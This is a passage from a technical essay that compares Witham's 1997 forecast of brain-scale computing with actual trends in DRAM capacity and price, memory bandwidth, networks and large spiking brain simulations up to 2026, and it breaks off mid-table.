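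Witham's rate was thus realistic for disks when he wrote, though his 10^8 bytes must be DRAM, since an ordinary desktop already had a disk of several gigabytes. Disks did not sustain that rate either. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* estimates that prices fell tenfold every 4.6 years on average between 1955 and 2015, which means capacity per dollar grew about 150-fold per decade. It finds that prices fell little between 2011 and 2015.

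### Slower growth after 2010

AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* fits a curve to McCallum's prices, converted to 2020 dollars. The price per gigabyte fell by 36% a year from 1957 to 2018, or tenfold every 5.1 years. From 2010 onwards it fell by only 15% a year, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take 14 years.

AI Impacts found much the same slowdown in price data from the market research firm Objective Analysis, but could not establish where the data came from. The data may include McCallum's own, so they are a weak independent check. Chip capacity is better evidence because it does not depend on prices. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, report that quadrupling capacity from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten years, while earlier fourfold increases took three to six.

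| What is growing | Period | Published rate | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM capacity per dollar, McCallum | 1957–2018 | Tenfold every 5.1 years | 91 |
| DRAM capacity per dollar, McCallum | 2010–18 | Tenfold every 14 years | 5.2 |
| DRAM capacity per dollar, Objective Analysis | 1991–2019 | Tenfold every 5.8 years | 53 |
| DRAM capacity per dollar, Objective Analysis | 2010–19 | Tenfold every 18.5 years | 3.5 |
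| DRAM capacity per chip | Before 2014 | Fourfold every 3–6 years | 10–100 |
| DRAM capacity per chip | Since 2014 | Fourfold in over 10 years | Under 4 |
| Flash capacity | Recent years | Doubling every 3 years | 10 |

DRAM chip capacity now grows about fourfold per decade, compared with a hundredfold in the 1980s. Samsung announced a 32-gigabit chip in 2023, nine years after the first 8-gigabit ones. The exact rate depends on whether chips are dated from their announcement or from common use, which usually comes some time later, but both methods give roughly the same result.

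### Why the capacitor can hardly shrink

A smaller transistor switches at least as well as a larger one, but a smaller capacitor holds less charge. This matters because the chip reads a bit from the change in voltage on the shared wire:

> change in voltage = half the supply voltage × cell capacitance ÷ (cell capacitance + wire capacitance)

A modern cell has a capacitance of very roughly 10 femtofarads (a femtofarad is 10^-15 farads), and DDR5, the current type of PC memory, runs at 1.1 volts. If the wire has four times the cell's capacitance, the wire's voltage changes by a fifth of 0.55 volts, or 0.11 volts. If the cell had a quarter of that capacitance and the wire stayed the same, the change would be only 0.03 volts. The amplifier has to distinguish this change from electrical noise and from small differences between its own transistors. A smaller charge also leaves less time before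 leakage destroys the bit.

Manufacturers therefore need to keep the capacitance nearly constant while the space for each cell gets smaller. Capacitance depends on the insulating material, the area of the two surfaces and the distance between them:

> capacitance = permittivity of the insulator × area ÷ thickness

Permittivity measures how much charge an insulator lets a capacitor's surfaces hold at a given voltage. Manufacturers switched to insulators with higher permittivity and made them only a few nanometres thick. To preserve the surface area, they changed the capacitor from a flat plate to a cylinder tens of times taller than it is wide.

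None of these methods can be taken much further. Electrons tunnel through a thinner insulator, as they do in small transistors. Taller cylinders are harder to etch evenly and can lean over and touch their neighbours. Narrower cylinders barely leave space for two conducting surfaces and the insulator between them. Storing several bits in each cell would not help much, because the amplifier would have to distinguish more voltages within the same small range.

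Flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, has kept growing because it needs no such capacitor. A flash cell traps charge in an insulator, which holds it for years without power. Manufacturers can build hundreds of layers of cells on one chip and store three or four bits in each cell. Ma and Patterson expect flash capacity to keep doubling every three years.

DRAM makers can also build upwards, but mainly by stacking finished chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits right beside the processor and has a very large number of connections. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the largest stack held 4 gigabytes in 2013 and holds 64 in 2026, because it has four times as many chips and each chip holds four times as much memory. That 16-fold increase is about eightfold per decade.

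Stacking does not make memory cheaper the way shrinking did, because every extra layer is another chip to manufacture and taller stacks are harder to assemble. Ma and Patterson report that HBM became 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025. Ordinary DDR4 memory, the generation before DDR5, fell to about half its 2022 price by 2025.

### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

McCallum's list ends in April 2025, with memory at $1.57 per gigabyte. The Stanford DAM Project's *Memory Prices* continues his record using the prices of the cheapest new modules on Amazon each month. In August 2026 it listed DDR5 at $11.41 to $13.28 per gigabyte, according to *AI khiến giá RAM quay về mặt bằng gần 20 năm trước*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức.

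That is a seven- or eightfold rise in sixteen months, although the April 2025 module used the older DDR4 memory. The increase is slightly smaller when both prices are for the same type of memory. The average price of a 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit rose from $222 in August 2025 to $1,272 a year later, nearly six times as much, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* (2026).

The main cause is demand from AI companies, whose chips need HBM, which comes from the same factories as ordinary DRAM. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025), which reports findings from the market research firm TrendForce, puts the price of HBM3e, the newest type in mid-2025, at more than four times that of DDR5, so manufacturers had good reason to favour HBM3e. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the HBM supply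 in 2025, and that HBM now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components.

HBM is only part of the explanation. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports that cloud companies were also buying ordinary server memory, because growing use of AI models led them to add general-purpose servers alongside the AI ones. TrendForce had expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM3e from early 2026, which would remove the incentive to make HBM instead, but by then factories were short of capacity for both.

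Memory contract prices, which large buyers negotiate every quarter, rose by 45 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025. They rose a further 95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Kundu's *DDR5 prices drop nearly 30%* (2026). They then rose about 80% and 40% in the next two quarters, according to *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise another 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, according to *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). Compounded, these increases would make DRAM about eight times as expensive as it was in the third quarter of 2025. The DRAM industry's quarterly revenue rose from $41 billion to $193 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

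How far this set the price back depends on the comparison. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire said it had returned to 2007 levels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scientist says RAM pricing has reverted to normalized 2007 levels*. McCallum's list does not quite support that, since memory still cost $24 per gigabyte at the end of 2007. The price first reached $11 in November 2008, rose again, and was last at $12 in December 2010. Adjusting for inflation, Kiến Thức matches the 2026 price to that of 2011.

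In the Stanford data, the price of the cheapest DRAM of any kind had returned only to about its 2018 level, but readers in the forum thread *Historical memory prices 1960-2026* noticed that this category included leftover DDR3 modules. DDR5 prices are a fairer measure for a new computer, because current machines can't use DDR3. By that measure, memory for a new PC cost about the same in August 2026 as in December 2010, before adjusting for inflation.

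This price rise came from a shortage, and manufacturers can still make chips as dense as before. Prices fell quickly after the 1989 peak and could do so again once new factories open. Ma and Patterson expect the price of ordinary DRAM to resume its long-run decline. There is little sign of that yet, and Tom's Hardware reports that the largest buyers have already reserved nearly all of 2027's DRAM output.

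At McCallum's prices, 10^14 bytes of DRAM would have cost $216 million in December 1997 and $157,000 in April 2025. By August 2026, the cost had risen to between $1.1 million and $1.3 million. Memory per dollar grew about 14-fold per decade from Witham's email to April 2025, but only about sixfold per decade if the period is extended to August 2026. Adjusting for inflation would raise these rates to about 18-fold and eightfold.

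### When each kind of memory passed 10^14 bytes

The supercomputer Roadrunner had 98 terabytes of memory in 2008, but this was divided among thousands of separate computers, each with direct access only to its own share. A program that needed data from another computer's share had to request it over a network.

In May 2017 Hewlett Packard Enterprise showed a prototype from its project The Machine, with 160 terabytes of DRAM in a single shared memory. Optical links let each of its 40 processing nodes directly access the memory of all the others. Witham's date for memory was exactly right for this machine. But it was a research prototype, far bigger than a workstation, and at that month's price of about $6 per gigabyte the memory alone would have cost nearly $1 million.

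A single flash drive reached the figure a year later, in March 2018, when Nimbus Data announced the 100-terabyte ExaDrive DC100. It was the size of an ordinary 3.5-inch hard disk and later sold for about $40,000. Other companies have since made larger flash drives, including a 245-terabyte one that Kioxia announced in 2025. Hard disks hold far less. The largest that Seagate announced in January 2025 held 36 terabytes.

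Ordinary hard disks were a much cheaper way to reach 100 terabytes. AI Impacts quotes McCallum's lowest disk price for May 2015, about 3 cents per gigabyte. At that price, the disks cost about $3,200, within the budget for a workstation.

The largest AI server racks still have slightly less memory than the brain-scale figure. NVIDIA's rack for 2026, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has about three-quarters of it, with about 21 terabytes of HBM attached to its 72 graphics processors and 54 terabytes of ordinary low-power DRAM attached to its CPUs. In 2025 NVIDIA announced a successor for the second half of 2027, Rubin Ultra, with 365 terabytes in a rack. IT之家 reports that the company is now considering building Rubin Ultra's HBM in stacks of eight chips instead of twelve because HBM is scarce. Each graphics processor would have a third less memory, but the same supply of memory chips would be enough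 for 50% more processors.

| Kind of memory | First example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM divided among the nodes of a supercomputer | Roadrunner, 98 terabytes | 2008 |
| Hard disks for a few thousand dollars | 100 terabytes at 3 cents per gigabyte | 2015 |
| DRAM in one shared memory | HPE's The Machine, 160 terabytes | 2017 |
| One flash drive | Nimbus Data's ExaDrive DC100, 100 terabytes | 2018 |
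| DRAM in one AI server rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 has 75 terabytes | Not by 2026 |
| DRAM in a workstation | 128 gigabytes to 2 terabytes | Not by 2026 |

### A workstation in late 2026

A well-equipped workstation in late 2026 has about 128 gigabytes of DRAM, and the brain-scale figure is nearly 800 times larger. Some workstations, such as those with AMD's Threadripper Pro processors, support up to 2 terabytes, which is still about 50 times too little. Few people will buy that much memory at current prices. Tom's Hardware found a 128-gigabyte kit at $3,399 in August 2026; the lowest price it had ever recorded for one was $329.

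Memory grew from Witham's 100 megabytes to 128 gigabytes in 29 years, a 1,280-fold increase, or about 12-fold per decade. The largest configurations grew at almost the same rate. Sun's Ultra 2, a workstation of the mid-1990s, took up to 2 gigabytes, so the maximum has risen about a thousandfold, or 11-fold per decade. Both rates are close to the tenfold per decade that Witham assumed for speed. He assumed that memory would grow a thousandfold per decade, but that much growth took almost three decades.

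Desktop processors' speed in ordinary instructions also grew about 11-fold per decade, so Bostrom's rule of one byte of memory for each operation per second has held up fairly well for desktops. The Pentium Pro's speed and Witham's 100 megabytes give 0.3 bytes for each instruction per second, and the sixteen-core chip of 2026 with 128 gigabytes gives 0.4. The rule fails badly for AI chips. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits and has 80 gigabytes of HBM, which is one byte for every 12,000 operations per second. That speed is brain-scale, but the memory is less than a thousandth of brain-scale.

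### Counting storage as memory

If storage counts as memory, a workstation could have had 10^14 bytes by Witham's date. In 2017 a buyer could have filled a large case with nine 12-terabyte hard disks, and a year later one flash drive was enough. Counting storage makes his date for memory nearly right, but partly by changing what is measured, since the million-fold gap includes only DRAM. Disks should then also count in 1997, when a desktop might have had 4 gigabytes of disk space. That makes the gap only 25,000-fold, and closing it in twenty years took growth of about 160-fold per decade, so the rate behind his forecast was still too high.

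Storage also takes far longer to reach than memory. Ma and Patterson give 10 to 100 nanoseconds for DRAM to begin supplying data and tens of thousands of nanoseconds for a flash card, hundreds or thousands of times longer. A hard disk takes about 10 million nanoseconds because it has to move its head and wait for the right part of the disk to come round. Speed has improved much less than capacity. *Technology Trends*, a slide from a computing course, gives fourfold growth every three years for the capacity of DRAM and disks, but only a 1.4-fold improvement in their speed every ten years.

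A brain simulation would run into this delay constantly, because the computer has to look up the synapses that each signal reaches. Flash drives read data in blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes. At Witham's 10 bytes per synapse, one block holds about 400 synapses. The Nimbus drive could do up to 100,000 reads a second, so even if the simulation needed every synapse in every block, the drive could supply only 40 million synapses a second. At the brain-scale speed, simulating one second of brain activity from this drive would take about 25 million seconds, or more than nine months. With the lowest current estimate, 10^13 operations a second, it would take nearly three days.

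Many small drives would be faster than one large one, since they can all read at once. Ma and Patterson describe a more ambitious design, high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks memory chips. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM stack with the same read speed, so about 200 flash stacks would hold 10^14 bytes. Each read would still take thousands of nanoseconds to begin, so a program would have to request most of its data well in advance.

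Flash also wears out as a computer rewrites it, so Ma and Patterson recommend high-bandwidth flash for data that rarely changes, such as the connections of a trained neural network. It could store the wiring of a simulated brain too. But if the simulated brain had to learn, the computer would have to keep updating its synapse strengths, which would need to be in DRAM.

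## Moving data between memory, processors and machines

Witham's two growth rates cover a computer's calculating speed and memory size. A brain simulation also has to move each synapse's data from memory to a processor, and each neuron's signals from one machine to the others. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that can move between memory and processor each second, has grown much more slowly than processor speed. The largest brain simulations so far have been limited more by moving and storing data than by calculating.

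### One megabyte for each MIPS

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, noticed that computers had always had about the same ratio of memory to speed. The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations a second. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million of each, a supercomputer of 1990 had a billion, and the newest supercomputers of 1998 could have a trillion. Moravec called memory divided by speed the time constant, which is roughly how long a computer needs to run once through its memory. It is one second at one megabyte per MIPS.

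Moravec thought customers kept the ratio of memory to speed steady by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or memory. The early Apple Macintoshes all ran at half a MIPS. The 1984 original had an eighth of a megabyte, which gave it a time constant of a quarter of a second, and people considered it very fast. Later models had half a megabyte, then one, then four, which raised the time constant to one, two and eight seconds. According to Moravec, the four-megabyte model was intolerably slow because owners ran programs big enough to fill the memory.

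Bostrom's argument that speed, rather than memory, would limit brain simulation relied on this ratio and on a high firing rate. The table compares how much memory different estimates imply for each operation per second, counting each signal as one operation.

| Estimate | Bytes per synapse | Operations a second per synapse | Bytes for each operation a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
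| Witham | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Moravec | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Witham's 10 bytes, current firing rates | 10 | 0.1 to 1 | 10 to 100 |

By Bostrom's numbers, a computer with one byte of memory for each operation per second has a hundred times more memory than it needs, but with current estimates of firing rates it has 10 to 100 times too little. Bostrom also considered a program that imitates a thousand neurons at a time and so needs perhaps a thousandth of the computing, which would make speed matter less. He expected this program to need at most a tenth of the memory too, and concluded that speed was still the more important quantity to track.

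### How long a machine takes to read its memory

Moravec's time constant assumes that the processor gets each byte as soon as it needs it, but a modern AI chip can process data much faster than it can read it from memory. Dividing an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory by its 10^15 operations a second gives a time constant of about 80 microseconds. The chip can read only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second, so reading all of its memory takes 24 milliseconds, 300 times as long. To keep the chip busy, a program has to do about 300 operations on every byte it fetches, whereas a synapse update does one operation on about ten bytes.

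Rough figures from Ma and Patterson give the time for a full pass through several kinds of memory.

| Memory | Capacity (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash card | 4,096 | 4 | 17 minutes |
| DDR5 module | 64 | 51 | 1.3 seconds |
| High-bandwidth flash stack (proposed) | 512 | 1,638 | 0.3 seconds |
| HBM4 stack | 48 | 1,638 | 0.03 seconds |

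Reading the entire contents of one of the largest HBM stacks still takes about 31 milliseconds, as it did in 2013, because capacity and bandwidth have both grown 16-fold since then.

### Ten thousand trillion bytes a second

Witham's brain has 10^14 bytes of synapses, and each synapse does its calculation 100 times a second. If the processor has to fetch the synapse's data every time, the memory must supply

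> 10^14 bytes × 100 = 10^16 bytes a second

The computer has to read its whole memory every 10 milliseconds, about three times as fast as an HBM stack allows. If a single H100 could hold all the synapses, fetching them would make the simulation run 3,000 times slower than real time.

NVIDIA's newest processor, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of memory in eight HBM4 stacks. At the standard rate of 2,048 gigabytes a second per stack, the memory supplies about 1.6 × 10^13 bytes a second. About 350 of these processors could hold the synapses, but reading them 100 times a second would take about 610. The difference is much larger for ordinary servers. A server with 24 of the DDR5 modules in the table has 1.5 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.2 × 10^12 bytes a second. It would take 65 of these servers to hold the synapses and about 8,000 to read them 100 times a second.

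Most of this reading is unnecessary if the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. The demand then depends on how often neurons fire.

| When the computer reads a synapse | Bytes a second | Rubin processors | DDR5 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every millisecond | 10^17 | 6,100 | 82,000 |
| 100 times a second | 10^16 | 610 | 8,200 |
| When a signal arrives, once a second | 10^14 | 6 | 82 |
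| When a signal arrives, once in ten seconds | 10^13 | 1 | 8 |
| To hold the synapses, without reading them | | 350 | 65 |

At realistic firing rates, the Rubin processors needed to store the synapses have far more bandwidth than the simulation uses, so on this arithmetic memory capacity is the limit. A higher synapse count doesn't change the comparison, because it raises the storage needed and the amount of data read by the same factor.

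The arithmetic is optimistic because it counts only useful bytes. HBM delivers data in pieces of at least 32 bytes and DDR5 in pieces of 64. For each signal, the processor may have to fetch one piece for the synapse, fetch another for the receiving neuron's running total, and then write that total back. With HBM this comes to 96 bytes of traffic for a 10-byte synapse. Programs reduce the waste by storing each sending neuron's synapses next to each other. But the receiving neurons are still scattered through memory, and in a large machine across thousands of processors, each with only a few of the sender's synapses.

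### The memory wall

In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted that processors would become so much faster than memory that memory alone would determine how fast programs ran. They called this the memory wall. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), by Amir Gholami and colleagues, illustrates it with a processor that finds 80% of its data in its cache and fetches the other 20%, or one piece in five, from DRAM. If each fetch takes more than five cycles, the processor finishes its other work and waits, so a faster processor would wait longer without running the program any faster.

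DRAM takes 10 to 100 nanoseconds to respond, or 50 to 500 cycles of a 5 GHz processor. At the slow end, the processor starts to wait if more than one fetch in 500 goes to DRAM. Many ordinary programs stay close to that rate because they reuse the same data, but a brain simulation does not. If a synapse receives one signal a second, its data will have left the cache long before the next signal, because the data for so many other synapses will have passed through.

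*Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) tested some remedies on an established brain simulator, including prefetching, in which the program requests data before it needs them. The changes reduced simulation time by up to half. *CerebroSim* tried prefetching synapses at different distances ahead and found that fetching the next one helped most. Fetching further ahead was less useful because most of the extra synapses had no signal to process.

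Three measurements of the divergence between processors and memory cover different periods. The table converts them to growth per decade.

| Source | Period | Processor speed | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and Memory Wall* | 20 years | 245 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Ma and Patterson, NVIDIA chips at 64 bits | 2012–22 | 80 | 17 | |
| *AI Hardware Accelerators*, A100 to B200 at 16 bits | About 2020–24 | 130 | 32 | |

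The top row is based on published increases of 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold over the 20 years. The speeds are peaks, so they probably include the gains from smaller number formats and matrix units. Ma and Patterson keep the format fixed in their comparison, and so does *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), which found that speed rose sevenfold and bandwidth fourfold between two NVIDIA chips. In these two comparisons, speed outgrew bandwidth by a factor of four or five per decade, compared with about 25 in the top row. The smaller factor is the better guide for a program that cannot switch to a smaller number format.

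The world's total memory bandwidth has grown much faster than any one chip's, because companies have bought so many chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the AI chips shipped from 2022 to the end of 2025 have a combined bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes a second, and that this total is growing 4.1-fold a year. The total is about 7,000 times Witham's figure of 10^16 bytes a second for a brain. If growth continued at that rate for a decade, bandwidth would increase more than a million-fold, but nobody could afford to buy chips that fast for that long.

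Epoch AI also estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is slower than the growth in bandwidth. The two estimates count chips in different ways, and buyers may have favoured chips with more bandwidth, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the memory wall. More bandwidth is useful to buyers because a language model produces its answer one piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model's stored numbers again for each piece. Epoch AI points out that bandwidth often limits this work more than computing does.

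Companies that run language models can answer many users at once, using each pass through the memory for all of them. A simulation of one brain serves only that brain, so it can't share memory reads this way. Several copies of the same brain could share the wiring data, but their neurons would fire at different times, so a synapse fetched for one copy would rarely be useful to the others at the same moment.

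Another way around the memory wall is to keep the data on the processor chip. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) argues that this suits brain models, which require little computation but frequent, irregular memory access. On-chip memory has a short, constant access time, whatever order the data is requested in. But its capacity is limited. Groq's chips have hundreds of megabytes and Cerebras's wafer-sized processors have tens of gigabytes, so holding 10^14 bytes would take thousands of Cerebras wafers. Ma and Patterson say that both companies later had to add external DRAM because language models had become too large for their on-chip memory.

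### Witham's network of 1,000 PCs

Witham's plan to save 30 years by using 1,000 PCs required a network, and he estimated how much traffic each PC would receive. His 10^10 neurons fire 100 times a second, which makes 10^12 signals a second in all. In the worst case, every neuron has connections on every PC, so each PC has to receive all of them. In the best case, each neuron connects to others on its own PC and on one more. The signals then spread out evenly over the 1,000 machines:

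> Worst case: 10^10 neurons × 100 signals = 10^12 signals a second
>
> Best case: 10^12 ÷ 1,000 = 10^9 signals a second

Witham then compared Fast Ethernet, the common office network of 1997, with a network running at 10^10 bits a second. He did not explain the extra factor of ten, but it would allow ten bits for each signal. The 10^10 figure is workable. In the best case, a PC receives signals from 10^7 neurons on other machines. If each neuron sends one bit every millisecond, 1 if it fired and 0 if it did not, the total is exactly 10^10 bits a second.

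Fast Ethernet carried 10^8 bits a second, so the network had to become 100 times faster, or 1,000 times if real traffic moved at only a tenth of the official speed. Over 30 years, that meant a 5-fold to 10-fold increase per decade. Witham thought this was achievable as long as the network used switches instead of one shared cable, since switches let many pairs of machines communicate at the same time.

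He was too cautious about the network. Ethernet reached 10^10 bits a second in 2002. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) reports that the European supercomputer JUPITER has links of 4 × 10^11 bits a second between its switches. That is 4,000 times Fast Ethernet, or about 19-fold growth per decade. Each computer in the Chinese supercomputer LineShine has eight connections with a combined speed of 1.6 × 10^12 bits a second, or 28-fold growth per decade. Ordinary PCs have gained much less. Many new desktops have a port with a speed of 2.5 × 10^9 bits a second, 25 times Fast Ethernet, although a card with a speed of 10^10 is cheap to add.

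Witham's worst case needs 10^13 bits a second by the same method, about six times what a LineShine node can receive. Current estimates of firing rates lower the requirement. If 86 billion neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second and each signal carries the 37 bits that identify its sender, the brain's signals total between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 bits a second. The rate a LineShine node can receive is in the middle of that range, but the node would still have to search every signal to find the few that concern its own neurons.

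Bits per second also overstate network performance, because the messages are tiny. In *CerebroSim*, which ran on LineShine, the average message was 357 bytes long. Network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, and messages this short would use about 4% of the capacity. Each process had to send signals to about 19,000 others on average. Contacting each one separately within a millisecond would leave about 50 nanoseconds per message, but one hop across the network takes 1,070 nanoseconds.

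A signal in the brain can take many milliseconds to travel along a nerve fibre, so a computer simulating it can hold the signal back, bundle it with others going the same way and still deliver it on time. *CerebroSim* did this, passing the bundles from node to node along fixed routes, and ran 59% to 262% faster than a version that used standard methods of group communication.

### Brain-sized networks on real machines

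Programmers have been testing these estimates for more than fifteen years. In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) survey the earlier simulations and describe their own. The table adds two newer ones. The last column gives how many seconds the computer needed to simulate one second of brain activity.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Memory | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
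| IBM's C2, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 147,456 processors | 144 terabytes | 643 at one signal a second |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 1.3 petabytes | 2,482 |
| K computer, later program | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 63,504 nodes | 1 petabyte | 322 |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | Roughly 0.2 to 0.4 petabytes | 65 to 119 |
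| NEST GPU, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 1,024 GPUs | 66 terabytes | Not given |
| *CerebroSim*, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | 10.6 petabytes | Not given |

The 2013 run on Japan's K computer is almost an exact test of Witham's estimate, because the simulated network had about 10^13 synapses. The K computer could do roughly 10^16 operations a second, ten times the brain-scale speed, and it had 13 times the brain-scale memory. By the estimate of 10^15 operations a second, the simulation should have run faster than real time, but simulating one second took 41 minutes.

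Part of the reason was the communication method. According to *CerebroSim*, the K computer's program collected the signals from every process and sent them all to every process, which is Witham's worst case. A later program on the same computer ran nearly eight times faster, with twice as many synapses and three-quarters as many nodes. It arranged its connections by the distance between neurons, which is closer to his best case.

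Regular, local wiring helps even more. Lu and colleagues give the neurons of the cerebellum only about 85 synapses each, in a pattern that repeats throughout. In 2019 a model of a cat-sized cerebellum with a billion neurons ran in real time on a Japanese supercomputer with 1,280 processors. A human-sized model with 68 billion neurons ran 416 times slower than real time on the K computer.

Digital Twin Brain was the first entry in the table with as many neurons as a human brain. It ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 times slower at 30 times a second. Four times as many signals took less than twice as long, so much of the time must have gone to work that doesn't depend on their number, such as updating the neurons and synchronizing the processors. Each GPU could read about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, or 1.4 × 10^16 for the whole machine.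 At ten bytes per synapse, running in real time at the lowest firing rate would need only a quarter of that. Lu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to memory access, communication and memory size, and say computation was not the bottleneck. The brain's wiring is very uneven, so some processors handled far more traffic than others.

The model also saved memory by not storing information about individual synapses, as Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. Their own simulator, NEST GPU, does store it. They ran a random network on 1,024 GPUs with 64 gigabytes each, which left at most 25 bytes for each of its 2.6 trillion synapses. GPU memory limited the size of the network. In a separate test, a model of the vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, with 24 billion synapses, took 32 older GPUs because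 each had room for only one area. It ran about 15 times slower than real time.

Golosio and colleagues calculated that JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, about the size of the human cortex. Futurism's *Computer Brain* presented this in January 2026 as a demonstration that such a network could run on JUPITER, but the measurements stop at 1,024 GPUs and the rest is extrapolation. The memory would be just about enough, since JUPITER's 23,536 processors have 96 gigabytes of HBM each, which comes to 23 bytes per synapse in total.

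*CerebroSim* ran a network with 10^14 synapses in 2026, using most of the LineShine supercomputer. Maruccia (2026), in *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*, reports that LineShine reached 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second on the LINPACK test, 2,000 times the brain-scale speed. The brain model sustained 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second, about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used. *CerebroSim* reports that the main calculation took about 2,900 seconds but not how much brain activity it covered, so readers can't calculate the slowdown from it.

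The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes to store its data. Together these have 2.7 petabytes of memory, or 27 times the brain-scale figure. Increasing the number of nodes fourfold, to 18,432, made the model about 3.8 times as fast, which is close to the gain Witham assumed. A model of half the brain ran only 5.7 times as fast with eight times as many nodes, because each node had too little calculation left to do while it waited for signals. Witham's shortcut of adding more machines therefore stops working at some point for a brain of a fixed size.

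All these models treat a neuron as a single unit. Simulating neurons in more detail takes far more hardware. In 2025 researchers used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex with detailed neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* (2025) describes the model as having nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation took 145,728 nodes, while *CerebroSim* used an eighth as many for a network with almost 4,000 times the synapses.

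### Size and function

A network with as many neurons and synapses as a brain does not do what a brain does. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a human brain synapse by synapse, so programmers have to invent most of it. *CerebroSim* uses brain scans to estimate how strongly each small region connects to the others, then draws individual connections at random. It also draws synapse strengths and delays from a bell curve.

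That randomness saves a lot of memory because the computer can regenerate a synapse from the same random seed whenever a signal arrives, instead of storing it. In a test on part of the network, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Researchers at the University of Sussex had already used the method to run the macaque model on a single desktop GPU. The run took 35% less time than an earlier one on a supercomputer, according to NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs*.

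The method works only if the synapses hold no learned information. A person's memories and skills depend on the particular strengths their synapses have acquired, which no random seed will reproduce, so a copy of a real brain would have to store them all. *CerebroSim* leaves learning out because biologists do not yet know enough about how synapses change across the whole brain.

Evidence that these models behave like brains is limited. Lu and colleagues report a correlation above 0.65 between their model's activity and a real brain's during a visual task, but they had fitted the model to brain data, so some agreement was expected. *CerebroSim* produced different firing patterns for a normal brain and one with epilepsy, but its programmers acknowledge that simulations like theirs do not yet match the signals from brain scanners.

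Markus Diesmann, one of the NEST GPU researchers, argues for building large models because big networks can do things that small ones cannot. That is a good reason to run them, and testing his claim requires a very large machine. But as Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told reporters about the JUPITER plan, "We can't actually build brains", and matching the brain's size is not enough to simulate it.

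Slow simulations also make it hard to find out what is missing. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* notes that studying long-term learning requires simulating hours or days of network activity. At Digital Twin Brain's best speed, simulating one day would take 65 days. At the K computer's speed in 2013, it would have taken almost seven years.

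## When the gap closes under each trend

From the 1970s to December 1997, computer speed and memory both grew about a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, a million-fold gap closes in 30 years, so both would reach brain scale in 2027. Witham expected brain-scale speed in 2057 and brain-scale memory in 2017. A single chip reached brain-scale speed in 2022, but in late 2026 a workstation still has far too little memory.

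The table lists the projected dates above the actual ones. Each projection starts from the 1997 workstation and applies a constant growth rate per decade, given in brackets, until the machine reaches the brain-scale figure. The dates are based on rated speed and capacity and don't account for the time a machine spends moving data.

| | Speed: 10^15 operations a second | Memory: 10^14 bytes |
|---|---|---|
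| **Projected from 1997** | | |
| Witham's assumptions | 2057 (10) | 2017 (1,000) |
| Desktop machines, 1977–97 | 2026 (118) | 2028 (91) |
| Per dollar, 1975–95 for speed and 1977–97 for memory | 2026 (120) | 2027 (107) |
| Desktops and workstations, 1997–2026 | 2055 (11) | 2053 (12) |
| Per dollar, 2006–21 for speed and 1997–2025 for memory | 2046 (17) | 2050 (14) |
| Per dollar, 2023–25 for speed and 2010–18 for memory | 2032 (54) | 2081 (5.2) |
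| **Actual, by class of machine** | | |
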